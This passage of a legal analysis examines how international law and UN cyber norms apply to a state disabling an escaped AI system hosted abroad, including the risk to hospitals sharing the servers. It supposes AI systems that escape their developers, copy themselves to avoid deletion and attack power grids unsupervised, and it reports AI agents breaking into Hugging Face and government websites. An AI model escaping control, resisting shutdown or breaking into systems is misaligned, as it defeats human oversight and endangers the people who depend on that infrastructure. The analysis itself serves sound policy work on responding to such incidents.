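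If "malicious" describes a motive, an attempt to stop a dangerous AI system might not count as malicious. Painter's version supports this view to some extent, because it referred to using teams to enable online activity "intended to do harm". In paragraph 30 of the 2021 United Nations report, the experts also asked states giving technical assistance to act in good faith and not use the opportunity for "malicious activities", a contrast which suggests that motive matters.

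Security professionals, however, often call software malicious because of what it does to a computer without the owner's permission, whatever its author hoped to achieve. By this usage, a well-meant intrusion is still malicious. Even in a rescue, the operators would also intend some harm, since they would be disabling someone else's machines.

The good-faith argument is stronger here than under Norm 13(f), which doesn't contain the word "malicious". But it fits badly with the reasons for protecting response teams. Foreign teams share information with a national team because they expect it to help repair systems, and they would have reason to stop if it began breaking into systems. In paragraph 67 of their report, the 2021 experts suggested that states respect the teams' "domains of operation and ethical principles". The code of ethics of FIRST, an international association of response teams,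 includes a duty to recognise jurisdictional boundaries. Using a national team to disable hosting abroad would therefore be a serious departure from its role, even if a lawyer could defend the motive.

A government could avoid breaching the second sentence by giving the operation to a military cyber unit, because the sentence covers only response teams. The other norms would still apply, and the legality of the intrusion would not change. Outsiders may also doubt that the response team was uninvolved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Australia's equivalent belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate, which also conducts offensive cyber operations. Weaver recommended that states keep their national team's functions distinct from other government functions, but a foreign victim can't easily check which staff took part in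 an operation.

It is less clear whether the norm would bar a response team from supporting the military, for example by supplying the addresses of the AI system's servers or details of a flaw in the data centre's software. Painter's wording would have covered using a team to "enable" harmful activity, whereas the final norm refers to using one "to engage in" malicious activity. Supplying the means of an intrusion could still count as engaging in it. It would be especially damaging to trust if the information came from another team in confidence. Kerttunen and Tikk describe TSUBAME, a system through which teams in the Asia-Pacific region share observations of suspicious network traffic. Members would be less willing to contribute if one government used the data to decide how to break into a neighbour's network.

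The acting state's team could instead send the host state's team a technical request with the relevant addresses, the times of the activity and its evidence that the AI system is dangerous. The host state's team could check the evidence and contact the data centre, whose engineers could suspend one tenant without an intrusion. An honest request is also international activity, but it is not malicious and leaves the decision to people with authority over the machines. The 2015 experts encouraged response teams to exchange information on attacks and coordinate their responses.

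The foreign team would still need to know that the request was genuine. In January 2025 Ukraine's national team, CERT-UA, warned that attackers were impersonating its staff and asking people for remote access to their computers. Teams that already work together can confirm an unusual request through a known contact. This is another reason for a government not to risk the trust between teams by using its own team for intrusions.

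### Accusations against states

It is unclear whether any government has publicly accused another of breaking Norm 13(k). The UN experts' reports on the norms do not name offenders. Two earlier cases involved conduct close to what the norm covers, but neither was a clear dispute between states about it.

The first case involved espionage against people who defend a government's networks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds. The Associated Press reported in March 2021 that they had gained access to the email accounts of cyber security staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, including some who hunted foreign threats. The national response team is part of an agency within the same department. In April the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the campaign and, partly in response to it, imposed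 sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Russia denied responsibility. To explain its response, the White House stressed the scale of the compromise and the cost to private companies. It is also unclear whether secretly reading emails "harms" an information system that keeps running.

The other case concerned how a response organisation may use its skills. In 2014 the Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous internet use, removed a group of servers that had been used for about five months to try to identify users of its international network. It later accused the FBI of paying researchers at Carnegie Mellon University for the attack. The FBI called the accusation inaccurate. A US court confirmed in 2016 that the university's Software Engineering Institute had identified a defendant's internet address during research on Tor funded by the Defense Department. The institute houses CERT/CC,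 the first computer emergency response team. The research took place before the UN experts agreed on Norm 13(k), and the accusation came from a private organisation rather than a foreign government.

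## What the phrase "contrary to international law" lets through

Norm 13(f) covers only ICT activity contrary to international law, so a lawful break-in does not violate it, regardless of how many hospitals lose their records or what the operators intend. A government accused of violating the norm would probably argue that its operation was lawful before it argued about the meaning of "intentionally".

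Paragraph 15 of the experts' 2021 United Nations report would help that government, because it states that the norms are not meant to "limit or prohibit" anything a state may lawfully do. All UN members repeated the sentence in 2025, in paragraph 33 of the OEWG's final report.

### Whether the norm asks anything of a lawful operation

On a narrow reading of these passages, the norm singles out some unlawful operations as especially serious but does not restrict lawful ones. The text of Norm 13(f) itself contains the condition about international law, which is good evidence for this reading.

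On a wider reading, other governments can expect restraint and review even from a state that acts lawfully. Right after the sentence about lawful action, the experts wrote that norms reflect the international community's expectations and "set standards for responsible State behaviour". In paragraph 33, states called the norms "additional specific guidance" on responsible behaviour, which they would not be if they only repeated the law. Australia used similar words in its contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which collects governments' views on how international law applies to ICTs.

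The experts wrote that norms do not seek to "limit" lawful action, which is a problem for the wider reading. If a review board can refuse an operation that the lawyers have cleared, the review limits lawful action. But in paragraph 46 the experts only encouraged each state to set up its own review, so a government that cancels one of its own operations is applying a limit it chose for itself.

The two readings make most sense when applied to different passages. The "should not" in Norm 13(f) covers only unlawful operations, while the review in paragraph 46 covers any activity that may affect another state's critical infrastructure. A state with a sound legal case would not have violated the norm, but other governments could still criticise it if it acted without finding out who shared the servers. That criticism is much milder than an accusation of breaking the norm, so legality would remain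 the main dispute.

### The dispute over sovereignty

A remote shutdown could be unlawful because it violates the host state's sovereignty, intervenes in its affairs or amounts to a use of force. Sovereignty is the most likely ground and the most disputed. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes it as a state's supreme authority within its territory, to the exclusion of all other states. Governments accept that principle but disagree about whether a cyber operation can breach it without also being an unlawful intervention or a use of force.

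The Dutch government holds that respect for sovereignty is an obligation in its own right. It cites *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that the United States had breached a customary obligation not to violate another state's sovereignty. The German government also says it has sovereignty over cyber infrastructure on German territory, limited only by relevant rules of international law. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty has yet formed.

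*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) divides governments into three groups. The last column of the table applies each group's view to the hospitals in the example.

| View of sovereignty | Who holds it | A break-in that takes hospital records offline for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access is a violation | France and the African Union | Unlawful as soon as the operators get in |
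| Access is a violation if it causes physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions | Most Western states, and Japan | Probably unlawful, because the hospital's systems stopped working |
| Sovereignty is not established as a separate rule | Britain; the United States has avoided a clear position | Lawful unless it breaches another rule |

This disagreement affects Norm 13(f), because the fewer cyber operations a government considers unlawful, the fewer it thinks the norm covers. Britain and the members of the African Union joined a consensus on the same words, but a British lawyer could conclude that the norm does not cover a break-in that an African government considers a clear violation.

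The norm refers to a state's actual obligations, whatever the state believes them to be. If sovereignty is a rule of customary law, it binds even governments that don't want to be bound, except perhaps those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. But a court is unlikely to settle whether sovereignty is such a rule before an emergency shutdown or soon after one. In practice, each government would apply its own view, and the acting state's view would determine whether it went ahead with the shutdown.

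The British view still gives hospitals some protection, through a broad version of the rule against intervention. In a 2022 speech, Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, listed disabling hospital computer systems among the operations that could breach that rule if coercive. An AI shutdown that disabled a hospital could therefore be unlawful in Britain's view too, but critics of the shutdown would have to prove coercion.

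### How AI could change the dispute

States may want more legal protection as they invest in AI. Kurosaki reports that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had a total of nearly 130 national initiatives to build AI capabilities free from foreign control. An intruder could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or corrupt its training data without causing visible damage. Governments that judge violations of sovereignty by damage or lost functionality would find it hard to count such an intrusion as one.

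For this reason, Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards treating any unauthorized access as a violation. If he is right, more governments will consider a remote shutdown unlawful from the moment of the break-in, and Norm 13(f) will cover more operations without being reworded. The prediction is uncertain, and he acknowledges that a majority vote does not create customary law and that the United States opposed giving international law its own thematic group in the Global Mechanism.

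Tsvetelina van Benthem also asks, in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), whether a national designation such as Britain's, which made data centres critical infrastructure, affects what other states owe the designating state under international law. If it does, a host state could designate its data centres in advance to strengthen its claim that a break-in violated its sovereignty.

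The other question is whether a state can violate sovereignty without intending to. Van Benthem asks this about a government whose own AI system interferes with another country without its operators' knowledge, but the answer also matters when people carry out a shutdown. If the rule does not require intent, an unexpected hospital outage could be unlawful even if the operators targeted only the AI system.

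### Intervention and force

An unlawful intervention is coercive interference in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. In its contribution to the compendium, Australia described coercive means as those that deprive, or are intended to deprive, a state of control over inherently sovereign matters. Its examples included significantly disrupting another state's financial system.

The acting state could reply that it wanted to stop one dangerous system, not to change the host state's policy. This reply would be persuasive if the host state had no policy on the matter, but much weaker if the host state had examined the evidence and decided to let the system run, because the break-in would then override a decision its government was entitled to make. Asking first is still better, though a state that breaks in after a refusal is more open to the charge of coercion.

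In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of their 2024 book chapter, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully use a similar operation to sabotage China's AI development, for example by corrupting training data. They concluded that carefully designed operations might not breach the rule against intervention or the ban on force, depending on the data involved and the outcome the United States wanted.

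Their argument gives only limited support to an emergency shutdown. They did not consider whether the sabotage violated sovereignty as a separate rule, so a French or Dutch lawyer could accept everything they wrote about intervention and force and still call the operation unlawful. Corrupting a developer's data also does not switch off a hospital, which an emergency shutdown might do.

Most shutdowns would probably fall below the threshold for a use of force. To decide whether a cyber operation meets it, Australia compares the operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional use of force, counting indirect consequences that the state responsible could reasonably expect. These include deaths, injuries and serious damage to critical infrastructure, "including to their functioning". Suspending one tenant would fall well below the threshold, but knowingly cutting off several hospitals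 for days might come close to it, especially if officials expected patients to die.

A state has far fewer legal defences once its operation amounts to force. Countermeasures cannot involve force, and the rules on necessity are not meant to excuse it. That leaves consent, self-defence or authorization by the Security Council. A crude method could therefore harm patients and leave the acting state without its most plausible excuse.

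### Consent from the host state

An operation that would otherwise breach an obligation may still be lawful if the state has a recognised ground for it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed six such grounds in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat much of them as a statement of customary law. The grounds most relevant to a shutdown are consent, countermeasures, self-defence and necessity.

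If the host state consents, an AI shutdown is straightforward with respect to that state. Someone with authority must give the consent freely, before or during the operation. The acting state cannot presume that the host would have agreed if asked. A host state that forgives the operation afterwards gives up its own complaint but does not consent in the legal sense. Consent obtained by threats or by lying about the danger may be invalid.

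Consent covers only what the host state agreed to. If the state lets foreign operators suspend one tenant of a data centre, they cannot rely on that permission to cut power to the whole building. When asking for consent, they would need to describe the method and its likely effects, including any risk to hospitals.

The host state cannot consent on another country's behalf. Suppose it approves the shutdown and a hospital in a third country loses its records. The third country would have a weak claim that the operators entered its territory without permission, since the servers were elsewhere. It could more plausibly argue that they disabled systems that a hospital on its territory needed. Whether that breaches its sovereignty is unsettled, but the host state's approval would not be a defence.

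### Countermeasures against the host state

A countermeasure is meant to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), a study from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, sets out the conditions for using one, which include an earlier wrongful act by the target state, proportionality, reversibility and, except in urgent cases, prior notice.

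Because countermeasures require an earlier wrongful act, they would be ruled out in many AI emergencies. If a system escapes from a private developer and rents servers, the host state has committed no wrongful act. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that develops computing tools. OpenAI agents also hijacked a German website and hacked an Australian government website. EJIL: Talk! notes that these incidents involved companies, or companies and governments, and had not yet become disputes between states.

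The acting state could take countermeasures if the host state was using the AI system to attack other countries. It could also argue that the host had unlawfully failed to stop harm coming from its territory. Governments disagree about whether international law requires states to stop such harm, and ignoring the voluntary territory norm is not enough to justify a countermeasure. Australia accepts that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act originating from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it. But only states and other subjects of international law can commit internationally wrongful acts, so the actions of an AI system operating by itself may not qualify.

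CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, describes facts more favourable to the state requesting a shutdown. A cyber operation from State A apparently causes a fatal aircraft crash in State B. State B asks for the servers to be shut down immediately and announces several days later that it has had no reply. It is much harder to accuse a host state of breaking the law when it has left an emergency AI request unanswered for only three hours.

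Even if the host state has done wrong, the method must be suitable, and switching the machines off so that they can be restarted is easier to justify as a countermeasure than erasing their storage. In an urgent case, the acting state may skip formal notice of its decision and the offer to negotiate, but the Commission's articles still require it to call on the host state to meet its obligations.

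Harm to hospitals remains a problem, because a countermeasure excuses only breaches of obligations owed to the state that acted wrongfully. A third country may have to tolerate indirect effects, such as slower online services, if they breach no obligation owed to it. If the shutdown breaches such an obligation, for example by disabling that country's hospitals, the host state's misconduct does not excuse the breach. Countermeasures also cannot override obligations to protect fundamental human rights, so endangering patients is hard to defend even in the host state.

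### Self-defence against an AI system

States may use force in self-defence against an armed attack. In Australia's view, a cyber operation counts as one if it causes, or imminently threatens, damage equivalent to that of a conventional armed attack. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council.

Neither an AI system that has only copied itself onto rented servers nor a company that is training a powerful model has carried out an armed attack. Corn and Jensen thought China's development of AI extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The case would be different if an AI system were about to cause explosions at chemical plants or disable a power grid in a way that would kill many people.

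Australia holds that a state may act before such an attack begins. In the compendium, it quotes a 2017 speech by its then attorney general, George Brandis, who argued that a state may act when the attacker is "clearly committed" to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. His example was a cyberattack launched in a split second. Evidence that an AI system could carry out an attack would not be enough to show that it is "clearly committed" to one.

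The lack of a human attacker is another difficulty. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the view that a state may defend itself against a non-state attacker in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. This doctrine developed around armed groups, and it is uncertain whether an AI system that nobody directs could count as the attacker. Many governments reject the doctrine even for armed groups, because it permits force in a country that has not attacked anyone.

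Self-defence also does not clearly cover harm to a hospital in a third country, because the Commission left open how a state's right to defend itself affects states other than the attacker. A state could have a good case for acting against an imminent catastrophe and still face a separate claim from the country whose patients lost care.

### Authorization by the Security Council

The Security Council could resolve most of these problems using its powers under the UN Charter, which do not come from the Commission's articles. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that bind every UN member. Article 41 mentions interrupting "means of communication", and Article 42 allows force if other measures are inadequate. The Council could order the host state to switch off the AI system, or could authorize another state to do it.

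Such a decision would also take priority over third countries' conflicting treaty rights. The Council could require the operators to protect hospitals and restore service quickly. It has previously treated dangers with no human attacker as threats to peace, including the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

The Council can act within a day if its members agree. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. If one of those five countries hosted the system, or its leading company had built it, agreement might take too long or be impossible. A failed vote would also make it public that a shutdown was under discussion, and the AI system's operators or the system itself might find out.

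### Necessity and the oil tanker precedent

Necessity is better suited to an emergency because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. According to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a state can invoke it against dangers from non-state actors and to justify violating the rights of states that are not responsible for the danger. It could therefore justify a shutdown that violates the rights of both the host state and a third country whose hospital loses service, if the acting state meets every condition in Article 25 of the Commission's articles.

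A useful precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and its earlier attempts to deal with the spill. No government protested, and the Commission later cited the case in its discussion of necessity.

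Like the tanker, an escaped AI system would be private property that has become dangerous to another country. But the tanker was not on another state's territory, anyone could see the oil, and no hospitals depended on the ship.

### A grave and imminent peril

Article 25 requires a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest. Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest of every state, and protecting certain critical infrastructure may also qualify. The Netherlands lists electricity, water and banking as essential interests. An AI system that threatened to disable a national power grid would endanger such an interest.

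The danger must be real, not just conceivable. The Dutch government requires damage to be "imminent and objectively verifiable", although it need not have happened yet or be physical. The Czech Republic and Germany add that a state can act before it has worked out the total damage. The Czech Republic requires that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establish the peril.

Under these standards, the acting state would have a good case if it had caught the AI system inside the control systems of its own power stations, preparing to shut them down, but a poor one if it knew only that the system had escaped and was very capable. Escape shows that the developer has lost control, but the state would need further evidence connecting that loss to a grave harm.

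In the 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, about a dam project on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if its occurrence is already "certain and inevitable". Some officials might argue that any uncontrolled AI system of a certain ability will eventually cause a disaster. Experts disagree far too much about AI for such a general prediction to meet the ICJ's demanding test.

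The ICJ also held in that case that the state invoking necessity is not the only judge of whether the conditions are met. A government that kept its evidence secret to protect its spies might therefore be unable to justify the operation to others, even if it was right about the danger.

### The only way to stop the danger

A state cannot plead necessity if it has another lawful way to protect itself, even one that is slower, more expensive or less convenient. The Commission counted cooperation with other states as one such way. If the host state could have the AI company's account suspended in time, a foreign break-in would not be the only way to stop the AI.

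Defences at home count too. If the system is attacking a power grid over the internet, the grid's operators may be able to disconnect their controls and run the stations manually. The acting state would have to explain why this would not work or would come too late. Its case would be stronger if it could show that the host state's officials did not respond, the data centre refused to act and harm was likely within the hour.

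The operation must also be able to avert the danger. If the AI system has copies in six other countries, switching off one data centre may cause an outage at the hospitals that rely on it without stopping the system. Officials would need evidence that they had found the important copies, or that disabling this one would give them enough time to take other measures.

Necessity excuses only conduct that is strictly needed, which limits the method as well as the decision to act. A state that could suspend the AI company's account therefore cannot use necessity to excuse shutting down the whole building. If the state's operators have only crude controls, it may have to show that it had no time to obtain better access.

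### Hospitals and another state's essential interests

The next condition is that the operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Health care is surely one such interest, and shared hosting creates the greatest difficulty here. Germany's reasoning about serious physical harm helps the acting state show that its own citizens' safety is an essential interest, but it gives the same status to the safety of patients in the host state.

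Much would depend on how badly the shutdown affected hospitals. A ten-minute outage at a clinic with paper backups would probably not seriously impair an essential interest, but cutting off five hospitals for several days probably would. Hospitals have recovered slowly from ransomware, so a state could not safely assume that a short interruption would stay short.

The acting state might argue that it was choosing between delayed treatment for hundreds of patients and a catastrophe that would kill millions. The Commission's commentary partly supports such weighing, because it requires the interest the state is protecting to outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. On this view, a large enough danger could justify considerable harm.

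The text of Article 25 is stricter. It requires that the act not "seriously impair" an essential interest, with no exception for greater dangers. The Czech position follows the same wording, and France likewise requires that its response not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. Read literally, these statements limit the harm an act may cause, however great the danger it would avert. A government planning to disable hospitals could not be confident that a court would choose the more permissive reading.

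A state that overlooked a hospital could still fail the condition, because the condition concerns the operation's effect, not what the operators knew. Uncertainty about a data centre's tenants is therefore a more serious problem for necessity than for Norm 13(f), where the word "intentionally" means that a lack of knowledge might help.

The acting state's best response is to reduce the harm. If it can suspend a single tenant, or confirm before acting that the host has moved hospital systems to another site, it may never reach the limit. The more precise the operation, the less its legality depends on persuading others that patients' lives should be weighed against a predicted disaster.

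### When the acting state helped cause the danger

A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary argued that environmental dangers justified abandoning its work on the dam project. The ICJ rejected the argument partly because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission" to bring about the situation. The Commission adds that the contribution must be substantial, not incidental or peripheral.

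Suppose an American company built the escaped AI system and the United States wants to disable it in a foreign data centre. The US government is not automatically responsible for the company's mistakes. But if it had paid for the system, pressed the company to release it early or ignored clear warnings about its security, other states could argue that it had contributed to the emergency. The reference to omissions suggests that a failure to regulate might count as well.

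It is hard to predict when a tribunal would find that a state had contributed too much to a crisis to plead necessity. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors sued over its emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. One tribunal, in the *CMS* case, found that government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. Another, in *LG&E*, found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to it and accepted necessity for part of the period. Judges could disagree in the same way about whether years of AI policy had contributed to an emergency.

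A further problem could arise if the system escaped through a software flaw that the acting state had discovered and kept secret for its own spies, because the state would have left that flaw unfixed. Whether this was a substantial contribution would depend on how important the flaw was to the escape.

Countries with leading AI companies are therefore at a disadvantage. They may understand an escaped system best and have the skills to disable it, but they are also the most likely to have helped create the emergency. A country that had no part in developing the system could meet this condition more easily, although it might need technical help from the country where it was developed.

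### Which governments accept necessity

CCDCOE collects the positions of eight governments on necessity in cyberspace: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. All eight accept that a state may rely on necessity in some circumstances. Seven are European, so the list is weak evidence of what governments outside Europe think. It does not include the United States or China.

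Norway describes a case quite close to a shutdown. If someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an internationally wrongful cyber operation, Norway considers that the injured state may, under certain conditions, disrupt the operation there even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. The example assumes a wrongful operation, which normally means that a state is behind it. But Norway also accepts the plea of necessity against non-cyber perils, so it does not seem to limit the plea to wrongful operations.

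Germany allows active counter-operations in some situations where neither countermeasures nor self-defence is available, even if the state has not yet established where a cyber operation came from. But it warns against assuming too quickly that an essential interest is at stake. Sweden expects necessity to excuse a breach "only rarely". Japan and Switzerland largely restate the Commission's rule, so it is hard to tell from their positions how they would judge an AI emergency.

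France also mentions distress, a separate ground for officials who must break a rule to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care. It covers a pilot making an emergency landing in another country, but would rarely cover a shutdown, because the general public is not in the operators' care.

None of these eight governments rejects necessity outright, but others have raised more fundamental doubts. In 1990 the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal called the Commission's draft rule on necessity "controversial". The ICJ accepted necessity as part of customary law in 1997, but Kurosaki still describes the plea as "narrow and contested".

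*“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place*, a German law journal article, argues that using the customary law of necessity in cyber emergencies creates a problem for the rule of law, and it explores a treaty-based emergency regime instead. The same concern would apply in an AI emergency, because the government that identified the danger would also decide that only its own intrusion could stop it.

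*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, questions the account of necessity in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, though it grants that the manual's rule looks clear and convincing at first glance. That impression can mislead because governments, in their national positions, agree on most of the wording of Article 25 but have said little about how to weigh one country's patients against another's safety.

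### Whether an excused operation still violates the norm

A successful plea of necessity might not take the operation outside Norm 13(f), the critical infrastructure norm. The Commission wrote that necessity can remove the wrongfulness of an act "not in conformity with an international obligation". The state is excused, but the obligation remains and the state has not complied with it. Norm 13(f) refers to activity "contrary to" a state's obligations, which, read very literally, includes an excused operation. The territory norm refers instead to "internationally wrongful acts".

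Consent and self-defence raise this problem less. Valid consent sets the obligation aside for that occasion, and a state acting in lawful self-defence does not breach the ban on force.

The acting state has a good argument under paragraph 15, which says that norms are not meant to prohibit conduct that is otherwise consistent with international law. It would therefore be strange if Norm 13(f) prohibited an operation that the law excuses. The Czech Republic writes that a state meeting the conditions of necessity "acts in conformity with international law", even though its action does not conform to an obligation. Other governments could still disagree, because the UN experts did not explain how the norm applies to excused acts.

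The Czech view is more sensible, but the acting state would still have responsibilities under it. The state's excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, so it would have to stop interfering with the data centre once the danger had passed. The Commission's articles also leave open whether the state must pay for material losses. A hospital could therefore have a claim to compensation, through its own government, even though the operation violated neither the law nor the norm.

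## Asking the host state to shut the system down

A government that asks the host state to shut the system down isn't breaking into it, so it needs no legal excuse. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) describes how such requests should work in its explanations of the territory norm (13(c)) and the assistance norm (13(h)). The UN experts had cyberattacks in mind, so their procedure only partly suits an escaped AI system.

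### From detection to shutdown

Someone first has to notice the system and work out where it is running. The experts wrote in paragraph 30 that states are not expected to monitor all ICT activity on their territory, so the host state will often learn of the problem from abroad. The affected state should notify the state from which the activity is coming. Paragraph 29 also covers activity that only passes through a country, so a government that has traced the system as far as a relay server can notify the country where that server is located.

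The host state should acknowledge receipt of the notice. The experts added that an acknowledgement does not mean the host agrees with its contents, and that a notice does not by itself make the host responsible. These two assurances make it easier to reply quickly, because an official on the night shift can confirm that the message has arrived without conceding that the system is dangerous or that anyone in the country is to blame.

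The host should then make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether an internationally wrongful act has taken place. In an AI emergency, its officials would call the data centre, find out who rents the machines, compare the operator's logs with the foreign government's evidence and ask which other customers depend on the same equipment. Paragraph 23 encourages the competent authorities of both states to consult each other, and a direct call between technical staff may be the quickest way to test the evidence.

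If the evidence holds up, the host state should take "all appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps" to address the situation. Paragraph 30 limits this to reasonable steps within the state's capacity, by means that are "proportionate, appropriate and effective" and consistent with international and domestic law. The domestic law condition could be an obstacle, because many governments may have no power to make a company cut off a customer who has broken no law. Britain's government, for example, has resisted adding such a power to its cyber security bill. But the host state may not need to order anything. Hosting contracts commonly allow the provider to suspend a customer who attacks others or pays with stolen money, and a call from the police or the national response team may be enough to persuade the provider to do so.

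The assistance norm adds a second basis for the request, particularly in its second sentence, which covers mitigating malicious activity that comes from the host's territory. That sentence does not require the request to come from the victim. A government that saw the system attacking a neighbour's power grid could therefore write to the host on its own initiative.

Under paragraph 53, a state that receives a request for assistance should decide, in "as transparent and timely a fashion as possible", whether it can help, but it is not expected to guarantee a particular result. A host that suspends the AI company's account within the hour has therefore done what the experts recommended, even if the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

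Paragraph 34 of the OEWG's 2025 final report restates the assistance norm's sentence about helping a victim but omits the one about mitigation. The omitted sentence still stands because UN members reaffirmed all eleven norms in the same report. But a government asking for a shutdown would do better to quote the 2015 text, which includes both sentences.

### What "proportionate" means when hospitals share the servers

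Suppose the host's quickest way to stop the system is to have the operator cut power to a data hall that also serves three of the host's own hospitals and one across the border. An order to do so would certainly be effective. Whether it would be proportionate presumably depends on how the harm it causes compares with the harm it prevents, but the experts did not define "proportionate" or discuss a case where the host's remedy injures its own patients.

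In weighing the harm of a shutdown against the danger from the AI system, the host state can find out how many patients are on the wards, but it may have only a foreign government's word for the danger. It also has its own hospitals to protect, under Norm 13(g) and usually under its own law. The host could reasonably spend an hour checking the evidence, unless the evidence showed that an hour's delay mattered.

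The host state can use that hour to take steps an intruder can't. The operator can suspend the single tenant or move the hospitals' systems to another site. If the suspension works, the power can stay on. Meanwhile, doctors can print medication lists, and ambulances can go elsewhere. An order to cut the power that would be disproportionate at first might therefore become proportionate once the hospitals were running on backups. On this reading, "proportionate" means that the host should first try measures that spare patients, provided they can work in time.

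The hospital across the border must be considered separately, because the host can accept a risk to its own patients but not to its neighbour's. The review that the experts recommended in paragraph 46 would also apply, because they made no exception for a state's activity on servers in its own territory. A careful host would warn the neighbour before ordering the shutdown and give the neighbour's patients the same weight as its own.

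If there is no time for any of this, the host state must choose between the harm it can see a shutdown would cause and the harm someone else predicts if the system keeps running. The norms contain no rule for that choice. A host that refused to black out four hospitals because the evidence was thin, but suspended the AI company's account and kept investigating, would have a good claim to have followed the norms.

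### Where the norms fit an AI emergency badly

The territory norm covers only internationally wrongful acts, and a system that has escaped from a private company probably can't commit one. A reluctant host state could therefore reply that the norm does not apply. The assistance norm does not require a state to be behind the activity, but the activity must be malicious and aimed at critical infrastructure, and a system that copies itself to avoid deletion may not be targeting anything.

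The table applies the two norms to four situations. Its entries are inferences from the norms' wording, because the experts did not consider AI systems that nobody controls.

| What the system is doing | Territory norm | Mitigation under the assistance norm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself onto rented servers | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Breaking into an ordinary company abroad, with nobody directing it | Applies only on a broad reading | Does not apply unless the company counts as critical infrastructure |
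| Attacking a foreign power grid, with nobody directing it | Applies only on a broad reading | Applies if "malicious" describes the conduct and not a person's motive |
| Attacking a foreign power grid on a government's orders | Applies | Applies |

Paragraph 29 of the 2021 experts' report gives some support for reading the territory norm broadly, though on the wording alone the strict reading is stronger. The experts wrote that a state should not let "another State or non-State actor" use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. Criminals acting for themselves can't usually commit such acts, so the experts may have meant conduct that would be wrongful if a state did it. But a non-state actor sometimes works as a government's proxy, in which case the act is the government's and the sentence makes sense without the broader reading.

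The acting state has a stronger argument based on the order of the steps. The host should help establish whether a wrongful act has taken place, so its inquiry starts before anyone knows the answer. When servers in its territory are attacking a foreign power grid, the host can't tell at first whether a government, a gang or a runaway system is responsible, so it can't demand proof of a state's involvement before it investigates. This argument may persuade the host to open an inquiry, but it would not justify a shutdown if the inquiry found no state involvement.

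Governments have also applied the territory norm loosely. During the pandemic, the European Union called on countries to act against attackers on their soil, and it did not limit this to attackers who work for a state. That helps the case for a broad reading of the norm, although those attackers were people who meant to do harm.

Norm 13(a) has a wider scope than either. It calls on states to cooperate in preventing ICT practices that "may pose threats to international peace and security", without mentioning malice, critical infrastructure or wrongful acts, so it could easily cover an escaped system. But it is about developing measures together, so it would support an agreement drawn up in advance much better than an urgent request made during an emergency.

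Despite these gaps, a government can still ask for help and a host can still give it. The gaps matter when the host is unwilling, because the acting state then finds it harder to argue that the host has fallen short of a standard the host accepted. States could close the gaps by agreeing on an interpretation. In paragraph 34 of the 2025 report, they said they would welcome further discussion of the territory norm to build "common understandings".

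### The contact directory and the US–China channel

Paragraph 53 of the experts' report notes that a state asking for help benefits from knowing whom to contact. UN members opened a Global Points of Contact Directory for this purpose on 9 May 2024, and each state can nominate national contacts to it. According to the 2025 United Nations report, the UN Secretariat runs a "ping" test every six months, and states took part in a simulation exercise over four days in March 2025. In July 2025, states asked the UN's disarmament office to hold such exercises regularly and agreed to keep developing the directory under the Global Mechanism. They also urged members that had not yet named a contact to do so as soon as possible.

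The Secretariat has also drafted a message template. States described it as flexible and voluntary so that it would not slow urgent messages, and they underscored that technical requests should be "factual and objective". A government could meet that standard with server addresses, times and logs, but would struggle to do so with a forecast that the system will soon become dangerous, particularly if the forecast relied on secret intelligence or a disputed theory of how AI systems behave.

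A ping test can show only that a contact answers messages, not that the contact is able to reach a data centre's manager at night or has the power to order anything. In 2025, states were still proposing to study how the directory and similar measures could help in severe incidents affecting critical infrastructure.

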